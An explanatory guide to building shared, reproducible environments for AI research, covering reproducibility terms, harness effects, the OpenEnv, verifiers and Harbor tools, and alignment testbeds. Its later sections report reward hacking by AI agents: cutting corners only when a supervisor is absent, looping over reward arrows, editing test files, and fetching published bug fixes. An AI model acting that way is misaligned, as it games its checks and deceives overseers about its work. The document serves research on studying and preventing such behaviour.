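# Shared, Reproducible Environments for Research on AI Alignment, Multi-Agent Systems and Self-Improvement

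## What a research environment is and what it means to reproduce a result

A research environment is a program in which an AI system acts. The program presents some information (a screen, a web page, a line of text), accepts the system's response, updates its own state and returns a numerical score for the outcome. Researchers use environments to train AI systems, to test them, and to study how they behave over many steps without human help. Environments range from games of a few dozen lines of code to imitations of a whole office computer.

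Groups that want to build on one another's findings have to share these programs and agree on what it would take for one laboratory's result to hold in another. Discussing either requires a common vocabulary, which a small game is enough to introduce.

### A word game with six guesses

In Wordle, the player has six attempts to find a secret five-letter word. After each guess, the game marks every letter green (right letter, right place), yellow (in the word, wrong place) or gray (not in the word). If the secret word is "stale", the game marks the guess "crane" gray, gray, green, gray, green. It then marks "slate" green, yellow, green, yellow, green, which leaves only one possible arrangement of the letters.

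*OpenEnv Wordle with GRPO using TRL*, a tutorial from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, shows how to train a small language model to play Wordle. The *environment* is the program that picks the secret word, checks each guess and counts the attempts. Each guess is an *action*, and the coloured letters that come back are an *observation*. The score is the *reward*, which in the simplest version is 1 for finding the word and 0 otherwise. One game, from a fresh secret word to the last guess, is an *episode*. The saved record of every guess, row of colours and reward in that game is a *rollout*. The model is the *policy*, a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far.

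*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formalises this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting on incomplete information. At step *t* the environment is in a state *s*ₜ. An action *a*ₜ moves it to state *s*ₜ₊₁ with probability *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) and yields a reward *r*ₜ and an observation. The policy π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) gives the probability of each action given the history *h*ₜ. The goal is to maximise the expected value of *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …, where γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The word game is "partially observable" because the secret word is part of the state but the player never sees it directly.

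The *verifier* assigns the score. In the word-guessing game it compares two words; in harder tasks it may be a suite of software tests or a second language model. The *task set* is the collection of problems that the environment can present, in this case the list of secret words. The *sandbox* is the isolated machine or container in which the agent's actions take effect. It hardly matters for five-letter guesses, but it matters a great deal once an agent can run code and explore the system. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on medical tasks, runs each episode in a sandbox that hides the graders, the reference answers and the other episodes.

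A *seed* is the number that starts a random-number generator. Reusing it makes the same "random" words come up again. The *configuration* is the complete list of settings that defines one version of an experiment, including seeds. The Wordle tutorial does not fix all of its configuration. It installs the newest release of the training library, connects to a game server on the internet and passes no seed when it starts a game. This is harmless in a tutorial, but a group that ran the same code a year later could not be sure of playing the same game.

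The last piece of equipment is the *harness*, called a "scaffold" in some papers. A language model only produces text, so the harness is the code that extracts a guess from that text and feeds the coloured letters back. In the tutorial, the training library serves as the harness during training, and a separate short script does so when the finished model plays a test game. The two behave differently. If the model's reply contains the word "guess" but no opening brace, the test script hits an error and ends the game, so a poor test score may have nothing to do with the model's vocabulary.

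Changing the harness can affect an agent's success rate more than changing the model. In one controlled comparison in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing only the harness moved the success rate by 8.5 to 13.0 percentage points, while changing only the model moved it by 2.5 to 5.0 points.

Authors define "environment" and "task" differently. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses "environment" only for the states, actions and dynamics, and assigns the reward and the starting conditions to the "task". By that definition, "find the word" and "find the word in as few guesses as possible" are two tasks in one environment. Li and colleagues count the reward as part of the environment. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the industry that builds environments for sale, for a newsletter of the research group Epoch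 AI. They report that the boundary between the two words is "somewhat fuzzy" among companies in that industry.

### Training and testing in the same place

In reinforcement learning, the model plays many episodes, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the choices in high-scoring episodes more likely. The Wordle tutorial uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four finds the word, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success receives an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. For this reason,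 several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want a model to solve a new task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

The environment deals out words and scores guesses in the same way whether or not an algorithm updates the weights afterwards, so researchers can train a model in it, then freeze the weights and measure what the model can do. The tutorial uses the same environment class for both steps. Commercial demand is mainly for training. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

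The convenience carries a risk that a model may memorise the tasks it practised on, so that a test on those same tasks overstates its skill. This is one form of contamination. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned Atari video games into a test for general-purpose learning methods. To guard against a related problem, they tuned the settings of their methods on five games and ran the final evaluation on 50 others. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games but much worse on the others.

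### What three research programmes do with environments

Alignment researchers study whether a system does what its designers intended, and what its training taught it. Environments are useful for this because anyone can inspect where the reward differs from the intention. In Atari *Tennis*, none of the learning agents that Bellemare and colleagues tried did better than a policy that did nothing, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score in a way that the task's author did not intend. Language models do this too. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described how a model that has to fix a bug may look up later changes to the project and copy the fix. A company that sells training environments treats this as a defect to remove, but an alignment researcher may prefer to leave the opportunity in place and record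 which models take it.

Multi-agent research studies what happens when several systems act in the same world, which depends heavily on how the environment assigns rewards. The online overview *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* calls a task cooperative if all agents receive the same reward at every step, competitive if one agent gains at another's expense, and collaborative if the agents' goals agree but their rewards differ. In one of its examples, agents on a grid collect items, and they can lift an item only if their combined "levels" are at least as high as the item's, so two weak agents have to arrive together. For each agent, the others are part of the environment, so if they are also learning, the environment changes during the experiment. Li and colleagues surveyed environments for language-model agents and judged the existing ones inadequate for multi-agent work.

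Self-improvement research asks whether an AI system can improve a model, its training data or its harness. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates the research agent, which designs and runs experiments, from the target system, which consists of a model and its harness. Depending on the experiment, the research agent may change the training data, the harness, or both along with the training settings, and a fixed evaluation then scores the result. The agent with the best overall result, Anthropic's Opus 5, raised its target from 17.67% to 50.33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Meng and colleagues did not test whether the improved systems would be better at making improvements. *RSI-Env* (2026) includes a setting in which each accepted version of the model and harness conducts the following rounds, for up to ten rounds of three hours each, so a single run can last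 more than a day.

### Three senses of "reproducible"

The word "reproducible" has no settled meaning in computing. In 2020 the ACM, a large professional society for computer scientists, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). The same word can therefore refer to different achievements on papers from before and after the change. Three narrower terms avoid the confusion.

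An *exact repeat* is a second run that matches the first bit for bit, with the same words, the same guesses and the same rewards. It requires the complete configuration, though for large language models even that is often not enough, for numerical reasons. Attempting an exact repeat is most useful for finding faults, since any difference between the two runs must come from the software or hardware.

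A *statistical reproduction* is a set of new runs whose scores come from the same distribution as the original ones, though individual scores may differ, sometimes by a lot. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports ten evaluations of one unchanged harness on the same twenty puzzle games, with scores from 43.38 to 55.37 and an average of 48.53. A laboratory that ran the same test once and got 45 or 54 would therefore have no reason to dispute the original result or announce an improvement. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that some variation between runs remains even when the model's sampling temperature is zero, a setting meant to remove chance from its choice of words.

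A *replication* occurs when another group reaches the same conclusion from its own runs, and perhaps its own environment, even if the numbers differ. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) requires "qualitatively similar results" from a team that writes its own code.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) instead distinguishes only between studies that reuse the original data and code and studies that collect new data. Experiments with agents don't fit neatly into either category, because every new run of the old code produces new data. The report's standard for replication still applies well to these experiments. Under that standard, results should be consistent "given the level of uncertainty inherent in the system under study".

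A result can be reproduced in two of the three senses and fail in the third, as in this invented example. A laboratory trains a small model on the word game and reports that training taught it to deduce words from coloured letters. Its environment uses a fixed seed, so it draws the same 200 secret words in training and in the test. The model solves 35% of games before training and 91% afterwards. A second laboratory reruns the whole experiment with the same configuration on the same hardware and gets identical guesses. It then trains ten more models, with new seeds for the learning algorithm but the same 200 words, and all ten score close to 91%. The result has now been repeated exactly and reproduced statistically. A third laboratory writes its own version of the game, trains the same model on half of a new word list and tests it on the other half. The score rises only from 35% to 36%. The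 original model had learned which 200 words come up, and six guesses are plenty for a list that short. The first laboratory reported accurate scores but was wrong to conclude that training had taught the model to deduce words.

In the original Arcade Learning Environment, each Atari game always started in the same state, and the same joystick moves always led to the same outcome. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested an algorithm called the Brute, which searches for a good sequence of moves and then replays it. In the game *Asterix*, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a neural network that responds to what is on the screen. They then added "sticky actions", which gave the game a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous move instead of carrying out the new one. DQN's average fell to 3,123 and the Brute's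 to 308, close to the 288 that Bellemare and colleagues had recorded for random play under a somewhat different protocol. Exact repeats of the first experiment would have confirmed the Brute's high score without revealing that it depended on replaying a fixed sequence. Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions as the standard because they penalise memorised sequences while keeping results reproducible.

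### From Atari to language-model agents

The Arcade Learning Environment put dozens of games behind one interface, in which the agent receives the screen, sends one of 18 joystick actions and usually earns the change in score as its reward. OpenAI's Gym applied the same idea to simulated robots, board games and simple control problems. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, gave every environment the same basic commands for resetting it and taking a step. They also promised a new version number whenever an environment changed, so that nobody would accidentally compare scores from CartPole-v0 with scores from CartPole-v1. Shared environments let different groups test algorithms on the same problem, but did not make their comparisons reliable. Machado and colleagues found that users of the Atari games ended episodes at different points and measured training time in different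 units. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, reported that leading results were seldom straightforward to reproduce, partly because of chance variation in the standard environments. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, which presents Gym's successor, still described a lack of standardisation as an obstacle to research.

Language models then changed what an environment contains. Older simulators had a fixed set of actions and fixed dynamics, while an agent built on a language model writes free text, calls tools and reads web pages. The reset-and-step interface is still used, for example in OpenEnv, the framework that Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) introduced, but many more things around it can now differ between two runs. Builders often deliver an environment as a container, which packages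 its own files and software, and a different version of one program inside it can decide whether a task succeeds. When the agent uses tools, the harness and its settings can also differ. A network connection exposes the agent to web pages that change and to hosted models that a provider may update without notice. The study with ten evaluations of one harness could not rule out such updates, even though every setting it recorded was identical. Where no program can check an answer, a second language model often grades it, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of such graders. Tests of conversational agents often need another model to play the customer, so the score for a single conversation may depend on three language models, only one of which is being tested.

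## Specifying the environment and choosing an interface

A group that plans to share an environment should write down what the environment has to do before writing any code. A decision is easy to change on paper, but changing it after other groups have published scores makes those scores obsolete. The table lists six things to settle, with answers from an invented study of a calendar assistant. Readers can replace the answers in the last column with their own.

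| Item | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | One sentence that the results could answer with "no" | Does training on vague requests make a model look up a calendar before changing it? |
| Fixed | Everything that must be identical in the runs the study compares, with exact versions | Starting database, tools, verifier, harness, network access (none), model weights before training |
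| Adjustable | The few settings the study varies, and their permitted values | Wording of the request (identifier or description), training (on or off), seed |
| Logged | Enough to score an episode again without rerunning it | Every message and tool call, the final database, the reward, token counts, the reason the episode ended |
| Cost | A ceiling for one episode and for the whole study, and what happens when an episode reaches it | 40 steps and 15 minutes per episode, 2,000 episodes; an episode that reaches a limit counts as a failure |
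| Other users | Who else must be able to run it, and with what equipment and accounts | One outside group with a single GPU server and no paid accounts |

Which settings to fix depends on the research question. Most collections of web-research questions leave the choice of search tool to the harness, which suits a group that wants to test many kinds of agent. BrowseComp-Plus, one of the task sets in Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, instead comes with its own search tool and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. If two groups get different scores on it, they can rule out the search tool as the cause.

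Network access is easy to forget when specifying an environment. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested coding agents on real software bugs whose fixes are public. In early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network.

The limits in the table are also worth checking against what the software can enforce. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) capped two harnesses at 40 turns, but the software they used had no turn limit setting for the third, so only a 15-minute time limit applied to it.

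### One episode, step by step

OpenEnv, the framework behind the Wordle tutorial, has two parts, a client and an environment server. The server holds the simulated world. In Calendar Gym, an OpenEnv environment from the AI company Turing, that world is a database of users, calendars, events and permissions. The client is a small library on the researcher's computer that sends requests to the server, which may run on the same computer or in a data centre.

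An episode begins when the client calls `reset`. The server prepares a fresh copy of the world and returns the first observation. The call can include a seed and a task's position in the task set, such as number 12 in the test portion. In OpenEnv's *Core API*, the seed is optional, and the environment's author has to write the code that uses it.

The harness then shows the observation to the model and turns the model's reply into an action, which the client sends with `step`. According to OpenEnv's *Concepts*, the server returns a new observation, a reward, a flag for whether the episode is over, and any extra information the author attaches. The client keeps calling `step` until the episode ends. A third call, `state`, returns the server's own record of the episode, including its identifier and step count so far. This record is meant for the researcher. If an author stores something secret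 in it, such as the target word in Wordle, the harness must not pass it to the model.

The environment's author declares in advance which fields each action and observation contains and what type of value goes in each field. The server can then reject a malformed action before it changes anything. Such actions are common. In Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026), 51% of 500 failed tool calls used the right tool with wrong arguments, for example by omitting the calendar's identifier or giving a role as "admin" instead of "owner". A type check can't catch a well-formed request to change the wrong calendar. The author also has to decide how to penalize a rejected action, since a model that can retry without penalty will score better than one that loses a step for each mistake.

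Many environments also offer their actions as tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to list a server's tools and call them by name. Calendar Gym has more than 25 such tools, and any agent that supports MCP can use them without special code. The agent can call the tools, but only the researcher's program can call `reset`, because an agent that could restart the episode after every mistake would have a much easier task. For servers that real users depend on, OpenEnv has a "production" mode that switches off the web routes for `reset`, `step` and `state`. But not every environment supports MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) notes that Wordle still has its own action type, and advises checking before choosing how to connect.

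Episodes can finish in two ways, and the difference matters for training. An episode *terminates* when the task itself is over, and it is *truncated* when something outside the task cuts it off, such as a time limit. Running out of guesses in Wordle is termination, because six guesses are a rule of the game. Many training algorithms keep an estimate *V* of the reward still to come, given the history *h* so far. After each action, they adjust the previous estimate towards a target:

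- *r*ₜ, if the episode terminated;
- *r*ₜ + γ*V*(*h*ₜ₊₁), if it continues or was truncated.

Suppose an agent has found the right calendar and needs one more step when the time limit stops it. It has no reward yet, but *V* for its current position might be 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the correct target is about 0.79. A program that treats the cut-off as a real ending uses a target of 0, so the model learns that finding the right calendar has no value.

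For this reason, Gymnasium replaced its single "done" flag with separate flags for termination and truncation in version 0.26. OpenEnv's basic observation still has only one flag, so an author who needs the distinction has to add it. GRPO, the algorithm in the Wordle tutorial, doesn't use such an estimate, but its users still have to decide what reward a truncated attempt should get.

### Why the parts should be separable

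Four parts surround this loop: the task set, the harness, the verifier and the trainer, which updates the model's weights. A researcher who can replace one part without changing the others can tell which part caused a difference in scores. If the same code handles several parts, changing one usually changes another.

Success rates in Calendar Gym can depend heavily on the task set, even when the environment is the same. In one scenario, an agent had to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. Turing reports 89% success when the request included the calendar's identifier and 41% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. Some agents used the first calendar that seemed to match, and others made up identifiers. Turing's article does not name the models or give the number of attempts, so the gap may be quite different for current models. Even so, two groups using the same environment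 could report "Calendar Gym scores" that differ by 48 points only because they phrased the requests differently. The scenario files in OpenEnv's *Calendar Environment* keep the request, the starting database and the verifier's queries separate from the program, so a researcher can change only the wording.

The verifier should also be separate from the reward used in training. Calendar Gym's verifier queries the final database, for instance to check that Alice now has permission to edit Bob's calendar. Turing's sample code for a training reward instead adds a point for every successful tool call. An agent could earn a high reward by repeatedly listing its calendars, but the database query would still show that it had failed the task.

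Vats and Golev compared three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) by running two models in each on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line jobs such as fixing bugs and building software. Each pair of model and harness attempted every task once, with the same task instructions, tests and time limit. For each model, the three harnesses' pass rates were within 8 percentage points of one another. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, they were 48%, 50% and 50%. Token use differed far more. With the same model, Goose used about 28,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) per solved task, while OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many.

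Some of that gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. The published figures work out to about 750 tokens per turn for Goose and 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness normally resends its instructions and the conversation so far at every turn, and 750 tokens is very little for that. Vats and Golev relied on each harness's own totals and list token accounting as a possible cause of the gap, though they consider the overall ratio robust.

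Liu and Han found smaller differences in cost. They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and calculated the cost for the five models with list prices. For some models the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, and for one it cost three to four times as much. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, as did running the same harness again, while switching model changed 26%.

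This is hard to reconcile with the comparison in the previous section, in which the harness mattered more than the model. The most likely explanation is that the harness has a large effect only in particular pairings of harness and model. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on 445 tasks, probably because it did not continue replies that had hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led one of those two harnesses by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks.

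Settings within a single harness can matter just as much. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model and harness code fixed but changed the configuration so that the harness shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself. With a 20,480-token context window, this change raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a 262,144-token window, the two configurations did about equally well. A specification should therefore name the harness and fix both its settings and the size of the context window.

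Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) attributes part of the improvement in commercial agents to training models in the harness they will be used with, which is a reasonable argument against separating the trainer from the harness. But the resulting skill may not transfer. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which models trained on one harness's rollouts lost as much as 29 points in another. If the trainer and harness are separable, a group that chooses to train a model for one harness can also test it in a second and measure how much of the gain remains.

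### What OpenEnv, verifiers and Harbor standardise

OpenEnv, which Meta and Hugging Face launched in October 2025, standardises how client and server communicate and how authors package an environment. Hugging Face calls it "a protocol layer, not a reward framework", but *Concepts* tells authors to compute rewards inside the environment. Plans in June 2026 included support for rewards defined in other libraries. That month, a committee that includes Meta, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Prime Intellect took over coordination of OpenEnv, and in October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software for agents, announced it as one of four new projects. The OpenEnv documentation describes the project as experimental and warns that its interfaces may change, so researchers should record the exact release they used.

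Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing infrastructure for AI, develops the verifiers library. The company's *verifiers v1*, a preview from July 2026, divides an environment into a task set, a harness and a "runtime", where the work happens. The task set contains the data, any task-specific tools and the scoring.

To make harnesses interchangeable, verifiers places its own server between the harness and the model. The harness sends its usual requests, and the server translates them into a common format, forwards them and records the replies. This works with ready-made products such as Claude Code and Codex, which use different formats. The server can also set the sampling temperature for a harness that has no such option, which makes it easier to hold the temperature constant across a comparison.

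In the same month Prime Intellect released 23 existing task sets in this form, with about 365,000 tasks in total. About 198,000 are software engineering tasks, 137,600 search questions and 28,600 command-line jobs. A researcher can load and filter all of them with the same commands, and each set keeps its original grading method. Some of the original containers left the tests where an agent could read them, but the new versions hide them until the attempt is over.

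Harbor comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench, the original benchmark of command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench (2025) presented it as a way to run thousands of containers in the cloud and to use the same tasks for training and testing. A Harbor task is a folder with an instruction, a container definition and a test script. To run an evaluation, the user separately specifies the task set, sandbox provider, agent, model and number of attempts. The example in Terminal-Bench's instructions uses version 4.0.0 of the benchmark, the cloud provider Modal, Claude Code as the agent, Claude Sonnet 5 as the model and five attempts.

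With Harbor's defaults, two runs of the same command a month apart may test different software. If a user picks an agent from the outside registry that Harbor supports and doesn't specify a version, Harbor downloads the latest one. If the user doesn't specify reasoning settings, Harbor uses the agent's defaults.

| Part | OpenEnv | verifiers | Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Optional list of tasks; `reset` selects one | "Taskset", loaded in the same way for every collection | "Dataset", a collection of task folders |
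| Harness | Left to the user | Ready-made or custom, behind a common server | "Agent", ready-made or custom |
| Verifier | Written by the author, inside the environment | Written by the author, as part of the task | Written by the author, as a test script |
| Sandbox | Container behind a server | "Runtime", local or in the cloud | "Environment", a container, local or in the cloud |
| Trainer | Any that supports the interface | Prime Intellect's own, prime-rl | Separate libraries |

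Tools also differ in what they call an "environment". In OpenEnv, the word covers the simulated world, its rules and usually its reward. In Harbor, it means only the container. Prime Intellect's current documentation uses it for the control flow between agents, including how many work on a task and in what order. Groups that combine these tools should agree on one meaning before dividing up the work.

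OpenEnv is the natural choice for a world that keeps its state over many steps and that several training programs should be able to use. Harbor is simpler when a task is carried out in a container and a script can check the result. The verifiers library has the most support for training or testing one model in several harnesses. The choice is fairly easy to change later, because verifiers can load Harbor task sets and has early support for OpenEnv, and OpenEnv's catalogue includes a wrapper for Terminal-Bench 2.

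### Building an environment or reusing one

The best argument for reusing an existing environment is that other people have already found many of its faults. Prime Intellect checks its software tasks by running each one with the reference solution, which should pass, and with the code unchanged, which should fail. Only 2,232 of the 4,703 tasks in Multi-SWE, a collection of bugs in several programming languages, passed both checks. A group that built a similar environment from scratch would have to find the broken tasks itself, probably after training on them. An existing environment also comes with earlier results, so a group can check its set-up by reproducing a known score before it tries anything new.

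Researchers who reuse an environment inherit any faults that these checks miss. Many coding tasks come from real projects, along with the tests the programmers wrote for their own fix. Those tests may require a particular error message or internal function name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails. Prime Intellect acknowledges that its checks can't detect this problem, because the original fix always passes its own tests.

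Building a new environment makes sense when the research question depends on something that no available environment controls or records. A study of reward hacking, for example, has to log every use of a known loophole. Research on AI systems that improve other AI systems may need services for training and evaluating models, as in RSIGym. Avoiding contamination is another reason to build, because a group that needs tasks no model has seen will have to write some of its own.

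Groups can usually take the interface, harness and sandbox from an existing framework and write only the task set and verifier. An example in *verifiers v1* defines 100 addition problems, including the scoring, in about 20 lines of code. Simulating an office calendar with its permissions and separate databases is a much bigger job, so a group interested in calendars would do better to start by writing new scenarios for Calendar Gym. The rows of the specification table that an existing environment cannot satisfy show what the group has to build.

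### Why a shared interface does not make scores comparable

Two environments that share a standard interface, with identical `reset` and `step` calls, may still measure different things. OpenEnv's maintainers acknowledge that each environment "still defines its own behavior and scoring".

Scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Prime Intellect offers a quick version with 468, and Liu and Han used 492 because eight tasks need a public website to check the answer. Liu and Han excluded attempts that failed because of infrastructure errors from their pass rates, while Vats and Golev counted such attempts as unsolved. The code that connects a harness to a benchmark can affect scores even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

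Comparable scores require rules about how to run the tests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes the rules of the official Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Entrants must attempt each task five times in the benchmark's containers, without changing the time limits, processing power, memory or storage. They may choose their own harness, so the leaderboard ranks combinations of model and harness.

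A shared interface makes it easier to apply such rules and to check a disputed result. A group that doubts a comparison can load the other group's task set, harness and settings, substitute its own model and run the test again. Without a shared interface, the group would first have to rewrite the connecting code, which could change the score.

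## Setting up an environment for alignment experiments

An alignment experiment needs two scores: the reward that the agent pursues and a separate measure of what its designers wanted. One score is enough for a capability test, which only measures whether an agent can do a task. Alignment researchers also need a way to add or remove the temptation to misbehave while keeping everything else the same. They need full records of what the agent wrote and did, and the ability to save an episode partway through and resume it.

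### A visible reward and a hidden measure

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small environments that score an agent in two ways. In each one, the agent moves one cell at a time on a board of at most ten by ten cells. It receives a reward *R* but never sees the second score, a "performance function" *R*\*. If *R* and *R*\* are identical, the environment poses a "robustness problem", such as coping with a changed map. If they differ, it poses a "specification problem", because the reward leaves out something the designers care about.

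One specification problem concerns an absent supervisor. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. The short route crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent then loses 30 points for stepping on the tile. In the other half there is no penalty. The agent can see whether the supervisor is present. The designers want it to avoid the tile every time, so *R*\* deducts 30 points for stepping on the tile in every episode. If the short route takes 4 steps and the long one 8 (invented lengths), the average scores are as follows.

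| Policy | Average reward *R* | Average performance *R*\* |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 42 | 42 |
| Long route when supervised, short route otherwise | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the short route | 31 | 16 |

A learning algorithm that maximises reward will learn the policy in the middle row. Its reward is 2 points higher than the intended policy's, but its performance is 13 points lower. A researcher who recorded only *R* would call it the best of the three.

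Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, and both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. They trained each algorithm with 20 seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so anyone reproducing their curves has to apply the same rule.

Leike and colleagues argue that it is fair to judge an agent by a score it cannot see, because designers often specify rewards badly and a safe agent should follow an objective in spirit. They expected standard algorithms to fail, since those algorithms do not address the problem. A low *R*\* therefore shows that the reward and the algorithm together did not produce the intended behaviour. It does not show whether the agent knew its behaviour was unintended, a question that matters more when the agent is a language model.

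### Training language models in the same worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and published the code. They used GRPO to train four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Only two of their four training environments have a gap between *R* and *R*\*. Before training, every model size scored near the minimum in all four environments.

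| Environment | Gap between *R* and *R*\*? | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Yes | 7B: reward about 25 and performance about 10 in two of three seeds; the third stalled. 14B: about 40 and 25 |
| Boat Race | Yes | 7B and 14B: reward about 22, performance near 0, where completing laps would give about 50 |
| Distributional Shift | No | All sizes learned the task |
| Island Navigation | No | Most runs failed; one 14B seed came close to the maximum |

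Çağatan and Zhao ran the 7B model with three seeds in every environment. They ran the 14B model with three seeds in the environments without a gap, but stopped its other runs early because of the cost. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to circle a track but earns points for each arrow it crosses in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow. Giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore and showing them more of their own history did not change the outcome in the environments where Çağatan and Zhao tried these remedies.

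Island Navigation is a useful control because it has no loophole. Most models still learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode early and avoids the penalty for further steps. This suggests that the gap between the two scores does not explain every bad policy. However, the four environments also differ in layout and difficulty, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the gap.

The prompts in this study showed the grid and the permitted moves but did not state the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told one large untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race, its performance rose from −9 to 22. A sister model that reasons at length before each move reached 48 without being told the goal. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the missing instruction was not the main cause of the failures. But it accounts for more than half of the difference between the two models,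 so an environment should offer the prompt both with and without a stated goal.

Researchers now mostly study such problems in tasks closer to real work. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) still uses five gridworlds, but adds text scenarios, such as a database migration and a software deployment, with the same hazards. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* introduces three open environments, including a medical chat in which a model can earn reward through flattery. Coding tasks are the most common because a program can check the result.

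*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle to keep the hidden measure exact. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the puzzle file and the test file. The training reward *R*proxy is 1 if the test passes. The hidden measure *R*true is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. An attempt is reward hacking if *R*proxy = 1 and *R*true = 0, so no one has to judge the model's intentions.

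Of eight models trained directly in this environment, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of attempts at temperature zero and 85% at temperature 1, while Llama3.1-8B still almost never did. If researchers share only the environment, and not the model's earlier training data, another group could therefore get the opposite result from the same code.

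### Turning the temptation on and off

The cleanest design uses two copies of an environment that differ only in whether the shortcut works. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trains models on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, in one version with known loopholes and another with those loopholes patched. It reports five training runs per condition in one setting and four in another. The experiment tested whether fine-tuning a model on documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour would stop the hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour, and found that it did not. Such a study needs the patched copy to show how a model behaves after similar training without the hacking.

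The switch is easy to build if the verifier is replaceable. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a testbed that pairs a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier and one secure verifier.

Removing a shortcut must not make the task harder or easier to solve honestly. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms), which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success did not fall, which is good evidence that the changes removed little besides the shortcuts. In the same benchmark, models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had more on harder versions. An exploit rate measured on easy problems may therefore not predict the rate on difficult ones, and two versions of an environment are comparable only if they are equally hard to solve honestly.

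### BaitBench: optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) places the shortcut in the data, whereas many testbeds place it in the scoring system. An agent receives a training table, a public test table and a scoring program, and has to build a model that predicts a target value as well as possible. The shortcut improves the model's score on the public table but doesn't help on another table that the agent can't see.

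The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Repeated sources.** Rows come from named sources, such as users or devices, which appear in both the training and the public test table. The features explain about 40% of the variation in the target, and a fixed offset for each source explains another 40%. A model that memorises the offsets does well in public, but the hidden table contains only new sources.
- **Near-duplicates.** Every public test row has four near-copies in the training table with the same target. The hidden table has none.
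- **No signal.** The labels are coin flips, so no honest method can expect to beat 50% accuracy. The right response is to report that there is nothing to find.

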